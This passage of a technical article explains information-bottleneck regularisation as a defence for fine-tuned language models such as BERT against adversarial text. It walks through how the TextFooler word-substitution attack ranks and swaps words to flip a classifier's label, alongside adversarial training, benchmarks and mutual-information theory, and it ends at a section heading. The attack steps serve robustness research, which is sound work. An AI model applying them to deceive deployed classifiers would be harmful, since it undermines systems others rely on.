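# Information-bottleneck regularisation for robustness to adversarial text in fine-tuned language models

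## Adversarial text and mutual information

Information-bottleneck regularisation fine-tunes a language model with an added penalty on how much its internal representation reveals about the input text. Researchers hope that a representation containing little beyond what the task requires will also leave an attacker little to exploit. The attacks are small edits, such as replacing a few words of a negative film review with near-synonyms so that a classifier labels it positive, though any human reader would still call it negative. *InfoBERT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) applies the penalty to the vectors of single words, while *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) applies it to the vector of the whole text. Understanding either method requires knowing how these models represent text, how the attacks work, how researchers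 score a defence, and what it means for one variable to carry information about another.

### From tokens to a sentence representation

Much of this work starts from BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), a Google model that turns text into vectors. BERT first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000, and puts a classification marker in front. The first layer looks up a learned vector for each token and adds two more, one for the token's position and one for the segment it belongs to (some tasks have two texts as input). The sum is the word embedding. It doesn't yet reflect the surrounding words, so "bank" gets the same token vector next to "river" as next to "savings".

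A stack of transformer layers follows, 12 in the base version and 24 in the large one. Each layer recomputes every token's vector using the tokens on both sides of it. The stack outputs one contextual vector per token, with 768 numbers in the base version and 1,024 in the large. The classifier computes its answer only from the contextual vector at the classification marker, which serves as the sentence representation.

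BERT acquires its general knowledge of language in pretraining, mostly by predicting masked words in books and Wikipedia. Fine-tuning then adapts the model to one task by adding a single layer of classification weights and continuing training on labelled examples, which changes every parameter, including the word embeddings. Devlin and colleagues note that before fine-tuning, the vector at the classification marker is not a meaningful representation of the sentence. Fine-tuning largely determines what that vector contains, so this is a natural stage at which to add a penalty. Fine-tuning also takes little compute. Starting from the pretrained model, any of their results could be reproduced on a single Google accelerator in at most an hour.

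Liu, Ott and colleagues kept BERT's architecture in *RoBERTa* (2019) but changed the pretraining. They trained for longer, on about 160 gigabytes of text compared with BERT's 16, dropped a secondary objective of predicting whether two passages follow each other, and enlarged the vocabulary to 50,000 pieces. RoBERTa is a stronger model than BERT, but because the architecture is the same, a defence applied during fine-tuning can be used on both.

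### A word-substitution attack, step by step

A word-substitution attack searches for a few word replacements that change a model's answer but would not change a human reader's label. The usual example is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019). The attacker needs no access to the model's internals, only the predicted label and confidence scores for each submitted text.

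Take a sentence from their film-review experiments: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The classifier correctly calls it negative. TextFooler begins by ranking the words. It deletes each word in turn and records how far the confidence in "negative" falls:

importance(w) = F_neg(X) − F_neg(X without w)

If deleting "contrived" lowered the confidence from 0.95 to 0.70, the word would score 0.25. When a deletion flips the label, the score also includes the rise in confidence for the new label. The algorithm then discards stop words such as "the" and "are", because replacing them tends to make the sentence ungrammatical.

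The algorithm now takes the highest-ranking word and finds up to 50 candidate replacements with the closest vectors, using word vectors built for finding synonyms. Candidates must have the same part of speech as the original word and a cosine similarity to it above 0.7 (1 means that two vectors point the same way). The algorithm puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and uses a separate model to score how similar the new sentence is in meaning to the old one. Candidates that pass this check go to the classifier. If any of them flip the label, the algorithm picks the one that leaves the sentence most similar to the original, and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the classifier's confidence most and moves to the next-ranked word. In this twelve-word sentence, it replaced "contrived" with "engineered", "situations" with "circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", which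 changed the output of the classifier, an older kind of recurrent network.

BERT did little better. On film reviews, TextFooler cut the model's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing 16.7% of the words, using an average of 166 queries per text. Much of this drop came from the ranking step. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but chose them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

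Altering a text sometimes changes the label people give it. Jin and colleagues asked people to label 100 altered texts per task alongside the originals. The two labels agreed 92% of the time on film reviews and 85% of the time on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the task is to judge whether the second sentence follows from the first. Some of the disagreement is ordinary human noise, but some occurs because the alteration changes the correct answer. For example, if a kid in a red hat is running, "a kid is running" follows, but "a girl is running" does not. A model that changes its answer after that swap has made no mistake, yet the change counts as a successful attack.

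"TextFooler" also refers to more than one attack. TextAttack, an open-source library that many later experiments rely on, uses a word-similarity threshold of 0.5 because its developers found that the released TextFooler code used 0.5, not the 0.7 stated in the paper. They also corrected the sentence-similarity threshold to about 0.84 after finding a missing division by π. A lower word threshold admits looser synonyms, so the attacker has more substitutions to choose from.

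### Attacks as movements in embedding space

Theory needs a cleaner object than a list of synonym filters. Wang and colleagues therefore describe the attacker by distances between word embeddings. Let x be a sentence of n words with embeddings t₁, …, tₙ, let F be the classifier, and let o be an oracle that gives the correct label, in practice a human reader. An altered sentence x′, with embeddings t′₁, …, t′ₙ, is an ε-bounded adversarial example if

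F(x) = o(x) = o(x′), F(x′) ≠ o(x′), and ‖tᵢ − t′ᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε for every i.

Under this definition, the model labels the original text correctly but the altered text incorrectly, the human label stays the same, and no word's vector moves further than ε. The limit applies to each word separately, so the vectors of every word in the sentence may move at once. The number of words cannot change, so the definition excludes inserted sentences.

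The condition on the human label is stipulated. Closeness in the embedding space does not guarantee it, since "kid" and "girl" may well be close neighbours. TextFooler measures closeness in its own synonym vectors, not in the embeddings of the model under attack, so a swap that passes its filters may still move BERT's vector by more than ε.

The same picture underlies adversarial training, the main rival to the bottleneck penalty and often its partner. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues gave the standard formulation for image classifiers in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017):

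min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, L for the loss, y for the label and S for the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is training against it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates the inner maximum. It starts from a point inside S, then repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, takes a step that raises the loss, and moves the result back to the nearest allowed point if it has left S.

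Pixels can change by small amounts and words cannot. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, get round this by perturbing the embeddings. They point out that automatic word edits often fail to preserve the label, because a word's meaning depends on its context, and that training does not require the perturbed input to be real text. One PGD step on the perturbation δ is

δ_{t+1} = Π( δ_t + α · g(δ_t) / ‖g(δ_t)‖_F )

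where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, α is the step size and Π projects back onto ‖δ‖_F ≤ ε. The Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, so the whole text shares one budget. If all twelve words of the film review moved equally far, each could move by ε/√12, or about 0.29ε. Under the definition of Wang and colleagues each could move by the full ε. The same value of ε therefore describes a much weaker attacker in one paper than in the other.

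Running K steps of PGD takes K forward and backward passes through the network, compared with one for ordinary training. Zhu and colleagues observed that each backward pass also yields the gradient for the model's parameters with almost no extra computation, and that plain PGD discards these gradients. Their variant, FreeLB, averages the K parameter gradients and applies them in a single update, as though the batch contained K perturbed copies of every example. FreeLB still needs all K passes, and the "free" in its name refers only to the parameter gradients.

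Their main aim was better accuracy on ordinary text, and robustness to real attacks was secondary. They claim that an attacker in embedding space is strictly stronger than one limited to words, since it can reach points that no word occupies. This is true for words whose embeddings lie within ε of the original, but the argument does not extend to synonyms further away.

### Scoring a defence

Li, Xu and colleagues set out the usual measures in *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021). Clean accuracy is accuracy on unmodified test text. Accuracy under attack is the share of test items that the model still classifies correctly after an attack run against that model. The attack success rate is the share of attempted texts on which the attack succeeds, and the number of queries is the average number of times the attacker queries the model. For an undefended BERT on AG News, a set of short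 news items with four topics, Li and colleagues measured 94.5% clean accuracy and, under TextFooler, 19.1% accuracy, a 79.6% success rate and 317 queries. The success rate adds little to the two accuracy figures, since it can be estimated from them (1 − 19.1/94.5 is about 80%). The number of queries does add information, because an attack may succeed against two models but require far more queries for one of them.

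Accuracy under attack depends heavily on what the attacker may do. Li and colleagues let the attack change at most 30% of the words in a news item, limited it to 50 synonyms per word, and capped its queries at 50 times the length of the text. Zhang and colleagues allowed changes to only 15% of the words, yet their undefended BERT, with the same clean accuracy on the same dataset, was only 9.1% accurate under TextFooler. Jin and colleagues had reported 12.5% with no cap on changed words. A tighter cap should weaken an attack, so the setups must also differ in some other way. It is best to compare defences within one team's experiments, where at least the attack is the same.

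Accuracy on a fixed adversarial set differs from accuracy under direct attack. People write the adversarial text in advance, or generate it by attacking some other model, and every model is tested on the same text. Wang and colleagues ran TextFooler against BERT and RoBERTa and saved the output. An undefended RoBERTa scored 92.6% on ordinary SNLI text, 56.6% on the text made against BERT and 19.4% on the text made against RoBERTa. Much of the drop in accuracy therefore comes from tailoring the text to the model being attacked. Neither saved set was made using a defended model's own outputs, so such a model's score on either set may overstate its robustness.

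Two other fixed sets recur in this literature, and neither consists of synonym swaps. *Adversarial NLI* (ANLI; Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) covers natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a hypothesis follows from a context, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowdworkers received a context and a target label and were asked to write a hypothesis that a model would get wrong. They saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and had five tries in the first round and ten in later rounds. Two other people checked each hypothesis that the model got wrong, and a third broke ties. One context described melee weapons as used in hand-to-hand fighting. A writer offered "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", and the model wrongly answered that this followed.

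In the first of the three rounds, writers tried to fool BERT-large. The second and third rounds used groups of RoBERTa models whose training data included the earlier rounds, and the third added contexts from news, fiction, speech and how-to guides to those from Wikipedia. The test sets hold 1,000, 1,000 and 1,200 examples, all confirmed errors by the target model in that round. BERT-large therefore scores 0% on the first test set, compared with 33% for guessing. This selection also partly explains low scores for models closely related to the targets.

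*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) introduced Adversarial SQuAD, which tests question answering by adding a distracting sentence to the end of a passage. The main procedure, AddSent, starts from a question such as "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms and names with similar names, so "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign". It then picks a fake answer of the right type, such as "Central Park", and uses hand-written rules to combine the altered question and fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowdworkers fix the grammar and remove sentences that contradict the true answer, usually leaving several versions. AddSent tries them all on the model under test and keeps the worst result, while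 AddOneSent adds one at random. Across sixteen systems, AddSent cut the average F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, from 75.4% to 36.4%. Human F1 fell from 92.6% to 79.5% on AddSent but only to 89.2% on AddOneSent. Jia and Liang attribute much of the larger drop to taking the worst of several human attempts.

They also distinguish between two faults, which matters for any defence by compression. A synonym swap exploits oversensitivity, where the model's answer changes although the meaning stays the same. A distracting sentence exploits the opposite fault, a failure to tell a sentence that answers the question from one that merely shares its words. Making a representation less sensitive to wording is an obvious remedy for oversensitivity, but much less obviously one for the other fault. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) found that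 embedding-space training raised AddSent scores mostly by raising ordinary ones.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable Y that takes the value y with probability p(y),

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y).

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit; with natural logarithms it is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A label that is positive half the time and negative half the time has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. Conditional entropy, H(Y|C), is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, once C is known. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

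I(Y;C) = H(Y) − H(Y|C).

Suppose that the label is balanced and that C is a cue, such as the presence of a harsh adjective, which agrees with the label 90% of the time in both classes. Without the cue the uncertainty is 1 bit. With it, one label has probability 0.9 and the other 0.1, so

H(Y|C) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits

and I(Y;C) ≈ 0.53 bits. A cue that is right nine times in ten thus supplies only a little over half of the information in the label.

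An equivalent definition compares the joint distribution with what it would be if the two variables were independent:

I(Y;C) = Σ p(y,c) log [ p(y,c) / (p(y) p(c)) ].

For the example, this gives 0.9 log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 log₂ 0.2, which is again 0.53. The sum is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is never negative and is zero only when the distributions match. Zhang and colleagues start from this form because it lets them write I(X;T), the information that a representation T contains about its input X, as the average divergence between the distribution of T for one particular input and its distribution over all inputs.

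I(X;T) is calculated the same way. If the input contains one of two equally common synonyms, and the representation records which one but is wrong at random 10% of the time, I(X;T) is 0.53 bits. It would be 1 bit if the recording were perfect, and 0 if the representation treated the two synonyms identically. The information bottleneck objective rewards a low I(X;T) and a high I(Y;T). In a real encoder, the vectors have hundreds of dimensions and nobody can write out the probabilities, so the methods use bounds on these quantities.

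An attack can lower a classifier's accuracy without changing the mutual information between the label and the cue the classifier relies on. If a classifier learns to follow the cue that agrees with the label 90% of the time, and an attacker then reverses that cue in every text, the classifier's accuracy falls from 90% to 10%, but I(Y;C) is still 0.53 bits.

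## Why compression is expected to help

### The objective

Labelling a film review positive or negative takes at most one bit, but the sentence representation has hundreds of numbers, which encode much else about the text. The information bottleneck penalises this extra information. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) developed it as a general theory of compression in *The information bottleneck method*. A speech recording can shrink by orders of magnitude if only the words matter, because a transcript has far lower entropy than the sound. But the standard theory of lossy compression requires an engineer to specify in advance how much each kind of error matters, which engineers seldom know. Tishby and colleagues instead choose a second variable, such as the transcript, and keep whatever in the signal helps to predict it.

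For a classifier, the signal is the text X, the second variable is the label Y, and the compressed version is the representation T. Training should then

maximise I(Y;T) − β I(X;T).

The objective adds 1 for each bit of information T carries about the label and subtracts β for each bit it carries about the text. When β is 0, the objective does not reward compression. When β is 1 or more, a constant T is optimal, since T can never carry more information about the label than about the text. Tishby and colleagues attach β to the label term instead, so their β is the reciprocal of this one, and a larger value lets T keep more detail about the text.

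The encoder computes T from X alone, so I(Y;T) ≤ I(X;Y). A representation that reaches this limit is called sufficient because it keeps everything the text reveals about the label. A minimal sufficient representation does so with the smallest possible I(X;T). According to the review *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), most distributions have no exact minimal sufficient statistic, which led Tishby and colleagues to a trade-off controlled by β.

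The cost term splits into two parts:

I(X;T) = I(Y;T) + I(X;T|Y).

The last term, I(X;T|Y), is the information T carries about the text once the label is known, such as which of many negative reviews it came from. Substituting the decomposition into the objective gives (1 − β) I(Y;T) − β I(X;T|Y). For β between 0 and 1, the objective therefore rewards information about the label and penalises only this additional information.

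Tishby and colleagues also derived the form of the best encoder. With β as defined here, it is

p(t|x) ∝ p(t) exp( −(1/β) · D_KL[ p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t) ] ),

where D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The text x enters only through p(y|x), the probability of each label given that text. Two texts with the same label probabilities therefore get the same representation, however different their wording. The formula is not a recipe, because p(y|t) itself depends on the encoder, but it describes what the optimum looks like.

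### From compression to robustness

The argument that this should help against attacks has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Attacks work by changing information in the text that the task does not need.
2. The bottleneck penalty removes such information from the representation.
3. So an attacker has less to exploit.

The argument holds for some word swaps. Suppose "film" and "movie" are equally common in positive and negative reviews, whatever the surrounding words. Swapping them leaves p(y|x) unchanged, so the best encoder gives both versions the same representation, and any classifier built on it makes the same prediction for both. An ordinary fine-tuned model might well change its prediction, for instance because "film" happened to appear more often in the positive reviews it was trained on.

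The compression argument is harder to apply to other swaps. TextFooler, for example, replaces "contrived" with "engineered", and reviewers probably use the first word mostly in complaints and the second more neutrally. If so, the choice between them carries information about the label, and a sufficient representation has to keep it. Zhang and colleagues, who make the compression argument for text, describe non-robust features as "highly predictive", yet expect the bottleneck to filter them out along with "task-unrelated information". A feature that predicts the label is related to the task by definition, so the first premise fails for every attack that relies on such a feature.

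### Fragile features that predict the label

The idea that non-robust features are predictive comes from research on images. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a toy problem in which the most accurate classifier has to use such features. The label y is −1 or +1 with equal probability. One feature, x₁, equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of d further features is only weakly related to the label and follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1. With d = 100 and η = 0.3, any single weak feature predicts the label poorly, but the average of all 100 has mean 0.3y and standard deviation 0.1, so its sign matches y more than 99% of the time.

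An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 2η, here 0.6, cannot reverse x₁ but can move the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy. This attack reduces the accuracy of a classifier that uses the average of the weak features from over 99% to below 1%, while a classifier that uses only x₁ stays at 95%.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier avoids this trade-off, however much training data it has. If accuracy on ordinary data is at least 1 − δ, accuracy under this attack is at most 19δ. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can have at most 19% under attack, and one with 96% at most 76%. This is because an attacked example of class +1, with x₁ still correct, looks exactly like an ordinary example of class −1 whose x₁ is wrong. A very accurate classifier must get most of those ordinary examples right, so it gets the matching attacked ones wrong.

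One of their experiments gives compression more support. On handwritten digits, they obtained a robust linear classifier without adversarial training by training an ordinary one on only the features that correlated relatively well with the label. Adding weaker features raised its ordinary accuracy and lowered its robustness. Discarding information can therefore help when the fragile features are individually weak and the procedure drops them one by one. But the bottleneck penalises the information in the representation as a whole, and an average of a hundred weak features takes as few bits to store as one strong feature.

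Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, turned the distinction into definitions. A feature is any function f from inputs to numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels of ±1, it is useful if it correlates with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst allowed change:

useful: E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

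robustly useful: E[ min over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

Here Δ(x) is the set of changes the attacker can make. A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust. The ordinary training loss depends only on how useful a feature is, so training does not distinguish robust features from non-robust ones. I(Y;T) does not distinguish them either, because its definition does not include an attacker.

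To test whether non-robust features predict the label, Ilyas and colleagues took small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, perturbed each one imperceptibly until a standard classifier assigned it to a different class, and relabelled it with that class. To a human, the new training set looks mislabelled, yet a classifier trained on it reached good accuracy on unmodified test photographs. Only the perturbations linked the training images to their new labels, so the perturbations must contain patterns that also predict the label in ordinary images.

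Their other experiment removed information from the training images. Starting from an unrelated image, they adjusted the pixels until the penultimate layer of an adversarially trained network produced activations similar to those for the original photograph, and they kept the original label. A classifier trained normally on these images had good accuracy both on clean images and under attack, which supports the idea that removing information reduces vulnerability. But when Ilyas and colleagues used a standard network as the guide, the resulting classifier was accurate and had almost no robustness. Robustness therefore depended on which information they removed. The adversarially trained network guided that choice, whereas a bottleneck is guided only by the label.

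This account of adversarial examples is disputed. Ilyas and colleagues allow for other causes, and cite examples constructed by Nakkiran that do not exploit non-robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are, arguing that truly useful ones should be enough for learning good representations. If many attacks exploit bugs, the first premise becomes more plausible, since bugs carry no information about the task. Another problem is that some non-robust features are entangled with robust ones, so removing the non-robust features may damage the robust ones (*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, 2021). All of this evidence concerns images. For text, the "contrived" example suggests that predictive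 but fragile features exist, but does not show how many attacks depend on them.

### Two cues of equal value

An example, not taken from any of these papers, shows the objective's effect on a fragile feature. Suppose the label is balanced and a text contains two cues, A and B, which each agree with the label 90% of the time and are independent given the label. An attacker can set B to any value but cannot change A.

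A representation T that stores one cue carries 0.531 bits about the label. The information it carries about the input X is I(X;T) = H(T) − H(T|X), an identity that *The deterministic information bottleneck* (2016) uses. Without noise in the encoder, H(T|X) is zero, so I(X;T) equals the entropy of T, here 1 bit.

The representation could instead store a vote count with three values: both cues positive, both negative, or split. These occur with probabilities 0.41, 0.41 and 0.18, which gives an entropy of 1.50 bits. When the cues agree, they are right 98.8% of the time (0.81/0.82), and when they split, both labels are equally likely. The remaining uncertainty about the label is 0.82 × 0.095 + 0.18 × 1 ≈ 0.258 bits, so the vote count carries 0.742 bits of information about it.

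Of these two options, the vote count scores higher when

0.742 − 1.50β > 0.531 − β,

that is, when β is below about 0.42. Above that value the single cue scores higher, but the objective gives A and B exactly the same score. If training keeps A, the attacker is powerless. If it keeps B, the attacker can make every answer wrong.

| What T stores | Bits about the label | Cost in bits | Clean accuracy | Accuracy when the attacker sets B |
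|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.531 | 1.00 | 90% | 90% |
| B only | 0.531 | 1.00 | 90% | 0% |
| Vote count | 0.742 | 1.50 | 90% | 45% |
| A and B separately | 0.742 | 1.68 | 90% | 90% if the classifier follows A when they split |
| Majority, with a coin toss for splits | 0.531 | 0.82 | 90% | 45% |

The vote count is the minimal sufficient representation here. Storing A and B separately takes 0.18 bits more and adds only which cue disagreed, which carries no further information about the label. The penalty is supposed to remove this information, but a classifier needs it to follow A when A and B disagree. Any classifier that uses the vote count instead therefore cannot be robust, although keeping the information would not guarantee robustness, because ordinary training gives no reason to rely on A over B.

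The last row matters because practical bottleneck methods add noise to the representation. A noisy encoder can output the cues' shared value when they agree and choose at random when they disagree. It carries as much label information as a single cue while keeping only 0.82 bits about the input, so it scores higher than a single cue at every positive β. Once noise is allowed, the objective therefore never favours dropping just one cue. This agrees with the formula for the best encoder, which gives both kinds of disagreement the same output distribution because their label probabilities are equal. More compression makes the representation less informative about both cues but doesn't shift its reliance from B to A.

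### When the robust feature is the optimum

The example would turn out differently if the robust feature alone determined the label. *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues, 2021) constructs such a case, although its main experiments, on images, cast doubt on bottlenecks as a defence on their own. The label is again −1 or +1. When it is +1, the feature x₁ is uniform between 0 and 10; when it is −1, x₁ is uniform between −10 and 0. The other feature, x₂, lies between −1 and 1, and its sign agrees with the label 90% of the time. The sign of x₁ takes only 1 bit to encode and fully determines the label, so the optimal bottleneck leaves out x₂. The sign of x₁ is also usually much harder to reverse, since that takes a change of 5 on average, while a change of 1 is always enough for x₂.

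A model should therefore rely on the same feature whether the goal is compression or robustness. Korshunova and colleagues trained a variational information bottleneck with a two-dimensional T. This method replaces the exact objective with a bound that gradient descent can optimise, and its encoder adds Gaussian noise to T. Training ran for 1,000 updates on batches of 1,024 fresh examples. To imitate an attack on x₂, they tested the model on points where x₂ had the wrong sign. They avoided the usual small shifts of the whole input because these can change the true label when x₁ is close to zero. The model didn't rely on x₁ alone, and the attack succeeded.

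Korshunova and colleagues offer several possible reasons, including stochastic gradient descent, the approximate objective and the competition between its two terms, but do not settle on one. The encoder's noise may also contribute. When x₁ is close to zero, noise can hide its sign, so x₂ provides extra evidence that lowers the training loss. Even with two features and unlimited data, the existence of a robust optimum does not guarantee that training will find it.

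They also trained a bottleneck on the problem from Tsipras and colleagues, with d = 100 and η = 0.3. They expected the compression penalty to make the model rely more on x₁. The model was more robust than a plain linear classifier when they averaged its predictions over 12 noisy samples of T, but not when they used the mean of T.

The exact objective gives no reason to expect any advantage on this problem. The sign of x₁ is right 95% of the time and carries about 0.71 bits about the label, while the sign of the weak features' average is right 99.87% of the time and carries about 0.99 bits. Storing either sign takes 1 bit, so the fragile average scores higher at every β. The robustness that appeared with sampling must therefore come from something other than the preference for compression, such as the noise or the approximation used.

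### Too much invariance

A more general objection is that a model can ignore too much. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) defines an invariance-based adversarial example as an input altered in a way that changes its correct label but not the model's output or internal representation. Swapping "kid" for "girl" in the earlier SNLI example changes the correct answer, so a model that ignores the swap gets it wrong.

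Jacobsen and colleagues demonstrated the problem with an image classifier that can run backwards, from output to image. It outputs class scores and many other numbers that are not used to choose the class. They combined the scores for one photograph with the unused numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second photograph but produced exactly the class scores of the first. The network was no worse at classification than ResNet18, a standard network. Its error on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, was 29.5%, compared with 30.4% for ResNet18.

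"Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability" attributes this vulnerability to the ordinary classification loss, which rewards a network for predicting the label but not for using all the evidence. One experiment added a single pixel to each handwritten digit, and the pixel's position revealed the digit. A standard network made no training errors, but its error on test images without the pixel was 73.8% because it had learned to use the pixel and ignore the digit's shape.

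For the bottleneck, this is an extreme form of the two-cue problem. The pixel alone is a sufficient representation, so the penalty actively favours discarding the digit's shape. Jacobsen and colleagues' remedy does the opposite by pushing all evidence about the label, including redundant evidence, into the class scores. They train a second classifier to predict the label from the ignored numbers, and train the main network to make that impossible. With the same reversible architecture, this reduced the error after removal of the pixel from 57.1% to 34.7%.

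A defender of the bottleneck can reply that these networks developed excessive invariance under ordinary training, without a bottleneck penalty, and that the experiments do not test whether a penalty makes it worse. With a low β, the representation can also keep redundant evidence when no single cue is perfect, as in the vote count example. Reviews usually contain several imperfect signs of the reviewer's opinion, so they resemble the vote count more than the revealing pixel.

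Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) show in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that defences can make a network more likely to miss changes that alter the correct label. They altered handwritten digits within the limits that various defences allow, and asked 40 people to label the results. When edits to a few pixels had changed the human label, an undefended network agreed with the new label 80% of the time. The three networks most robust to such edits agreed 27%, 38% and 47% of the time. One defence had a mathematical proof of at least 87% accuracy under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. On 50 digits edited by hand within that limit, it matched the human labels only 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it assumes that such changes preserve the label.

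The underlying problem is that a distance measure may rate some label-changing edits as smaller than some harmless ones. A model that is stable within a fixed distance will then either miss those label changes or react to those harmless edits. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance measure without this flaw is as hard as solving the classification task itself. Word embeddings have the same problem, as "kid" and "girl" illustrate.

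Two findings weaken this conclusion. When Tramèr and colleagues also rotated and shifted the training digits, their networks agreed with people more often, though those trained against large changes still agreed less often than an undefended network. They also cite Engstrom and colleagues, who report that in robust networks it is hard to find two inputs with different labels and nearly the same internal representation. Invariance in the final answer can therefore differ from invariance in the representation. The defences tested were also not bottlenecks. They enforce stable predictions within a set distance of each input, whereas the ideal bottleneck merges texts with equal label probabilities and would keep "kid" and "girl" apart wherever the difference affects the answer.

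### Keeping what pretraining learned

In *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?*, Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021) question compression for a reason specific to language models. Pretraining gives the model general knowledge of language, some of which should help it handle reworded text. Fine-tuning gradually overwrites this knowledge, and adversarial training overwrites more of it because it takes longer and uses unnatural inputs. Their method, Robust Informative Fine-Tuning (RIFT), therefore rewards the model for retaining information.

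Let T be the representation in the model being fine-tuned and T₀ the representation of the same text in a frozen copy of the pretrained model. RIFT aims to maximise

I(T; Y, T₀) = I(T;Y) + I(T;T₀|Y).

The method uses the ordinary classification loss for the I(T;Y) term. For the other term, it takes a batch of texts with the same label and trains the model to match each T to its own T₀ among all those in the batch. Success at this matching gives a lower bound on I(T;T₀|Y). The texts share a label because the matching loss also spreads representations apart, which would work against separating the classes if it were applied across the whole dataset. Under attack on film reviews, BERT reached 77.2% accuracy with the label-conditional version and 76.1% without the condition.

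RIFT combines this with adversarial training. The fine-tuned model reads an altered text while the frozen model reads the original, and the full loss is

classification loss + β′ · (change in prediction caused by the alteration) + α · (matching loss),

with the change in prediction measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. The weight β′ has nothing to do with the bottleneck's β.

RIFT directly conflicts with the bottleneck because it raises part of the excess information, I(X;T|Y), that the bottleneck penalises. The part it raises is I(T;T₀|Y), which can be no larger than I(X;T|Y) because T₀ is a function of the text.

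Dong and colleagues tested RIFT against two word-substitution attacks on 1,000 texts per task. Genetic evolves a population of altered texts, and PWWS orders its substitutions by how much each word matters to the prediction.

| Model and task | Attack | Ordinary fine-tuning | Adversarial training | RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, film reviews | Genetic | 38.1% | 74.8% | 77.2% |
| BERT, film reviews | PWWS | 40.7% | 68.3% | 70.1% |
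| RoBERTa, film reviews | Genetic | 42.1% | 70.3% | 73.5% |
| RoBERTa, film reviews | PWWS | 45.6% | 63.3% | 66.3% |
| BERT, SNLI | Genetic | 40.1% | 75.7% | 77.5% |
| BERT, SNLI | PWWS | 19.4% | 72.9% | 74.3% |
| RoBERTa, SNLI | Genetic | 43.4% | 82.6% | 83.5% |
| RoBERTa, SNLI | PWWS | 20.4% | 79.9% | 81.1% |

Adversarial training accounts for most of the improvement, and retaining information adds between 0.9 and 3.2 percentage points. Clean accuracy drops sharply with or without the retention term. On film reviews, BERT's clean accuracy fell from 93.1% with ordinary fine-tuning to 78.3% with RIFT. The retention term did not cause this drop, since on SNLI it raised BERT's clean accuracy from 79.4% under adversarial training alone to 80.5%. More retention is not always better. On film reviews, accuracy under the Genetic attack peaked at α = 0.1 and was a point lower at α = 0.3.

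Dong and colleagues accept that restricting information can help a model ignore spurious features, but warn that it may also remove robust ones. Their results make this warning plausible, but they do not test it, because they compare RIFT with other forms of adversarial training, not with a bottleneck. The two approaches may be less opposed in practice than in their formulas, because RIFT protects only what the pretrained model already encodes and a bottleneck with a low β discards only part of the excess information. Zhang and colleagues also rely on pretraining. They place their bottleneck after BERT's last layer, so that it compresses features that already reflect context.

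## Penalising information in word embeddings

InfoBERT applies its bottleneck penalty at BERT's first layer, unlike the sentence-level method. Wang and colleagues take T to be the list of word embeddings T₁, …, Tₙ. They treat the transformer layers and classification weights above the embeddings as a single classifier q(y|t) that predicts the label from T.

Ordinary fine-tuning already takes care of the label term, because for any such classifier

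I(Y;T) ≥ E[ log q(y|t) ],

and the right-hand side is the usual classification loss with its sign reversed. (The full bound also includes H(Y), which training cannot change.) Only I(X;T) needs something new, and it is very hard to compute. BERT-large uses 1,024 numbers per token, and Wang and colleagues allow up to 128 tokens for inference tasks and 384 for question answering, so T can have 131,072 or even 393,216 dimensions. They therefore replace I(X;T) with a sum over single tokens, which gives the localised objective:

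maximise I(Y;T) − nβ Σ I(Xᵢ;Tᵢ).

Each term of the sum involves one token and one vector.

### Why the sum is a valid substitute

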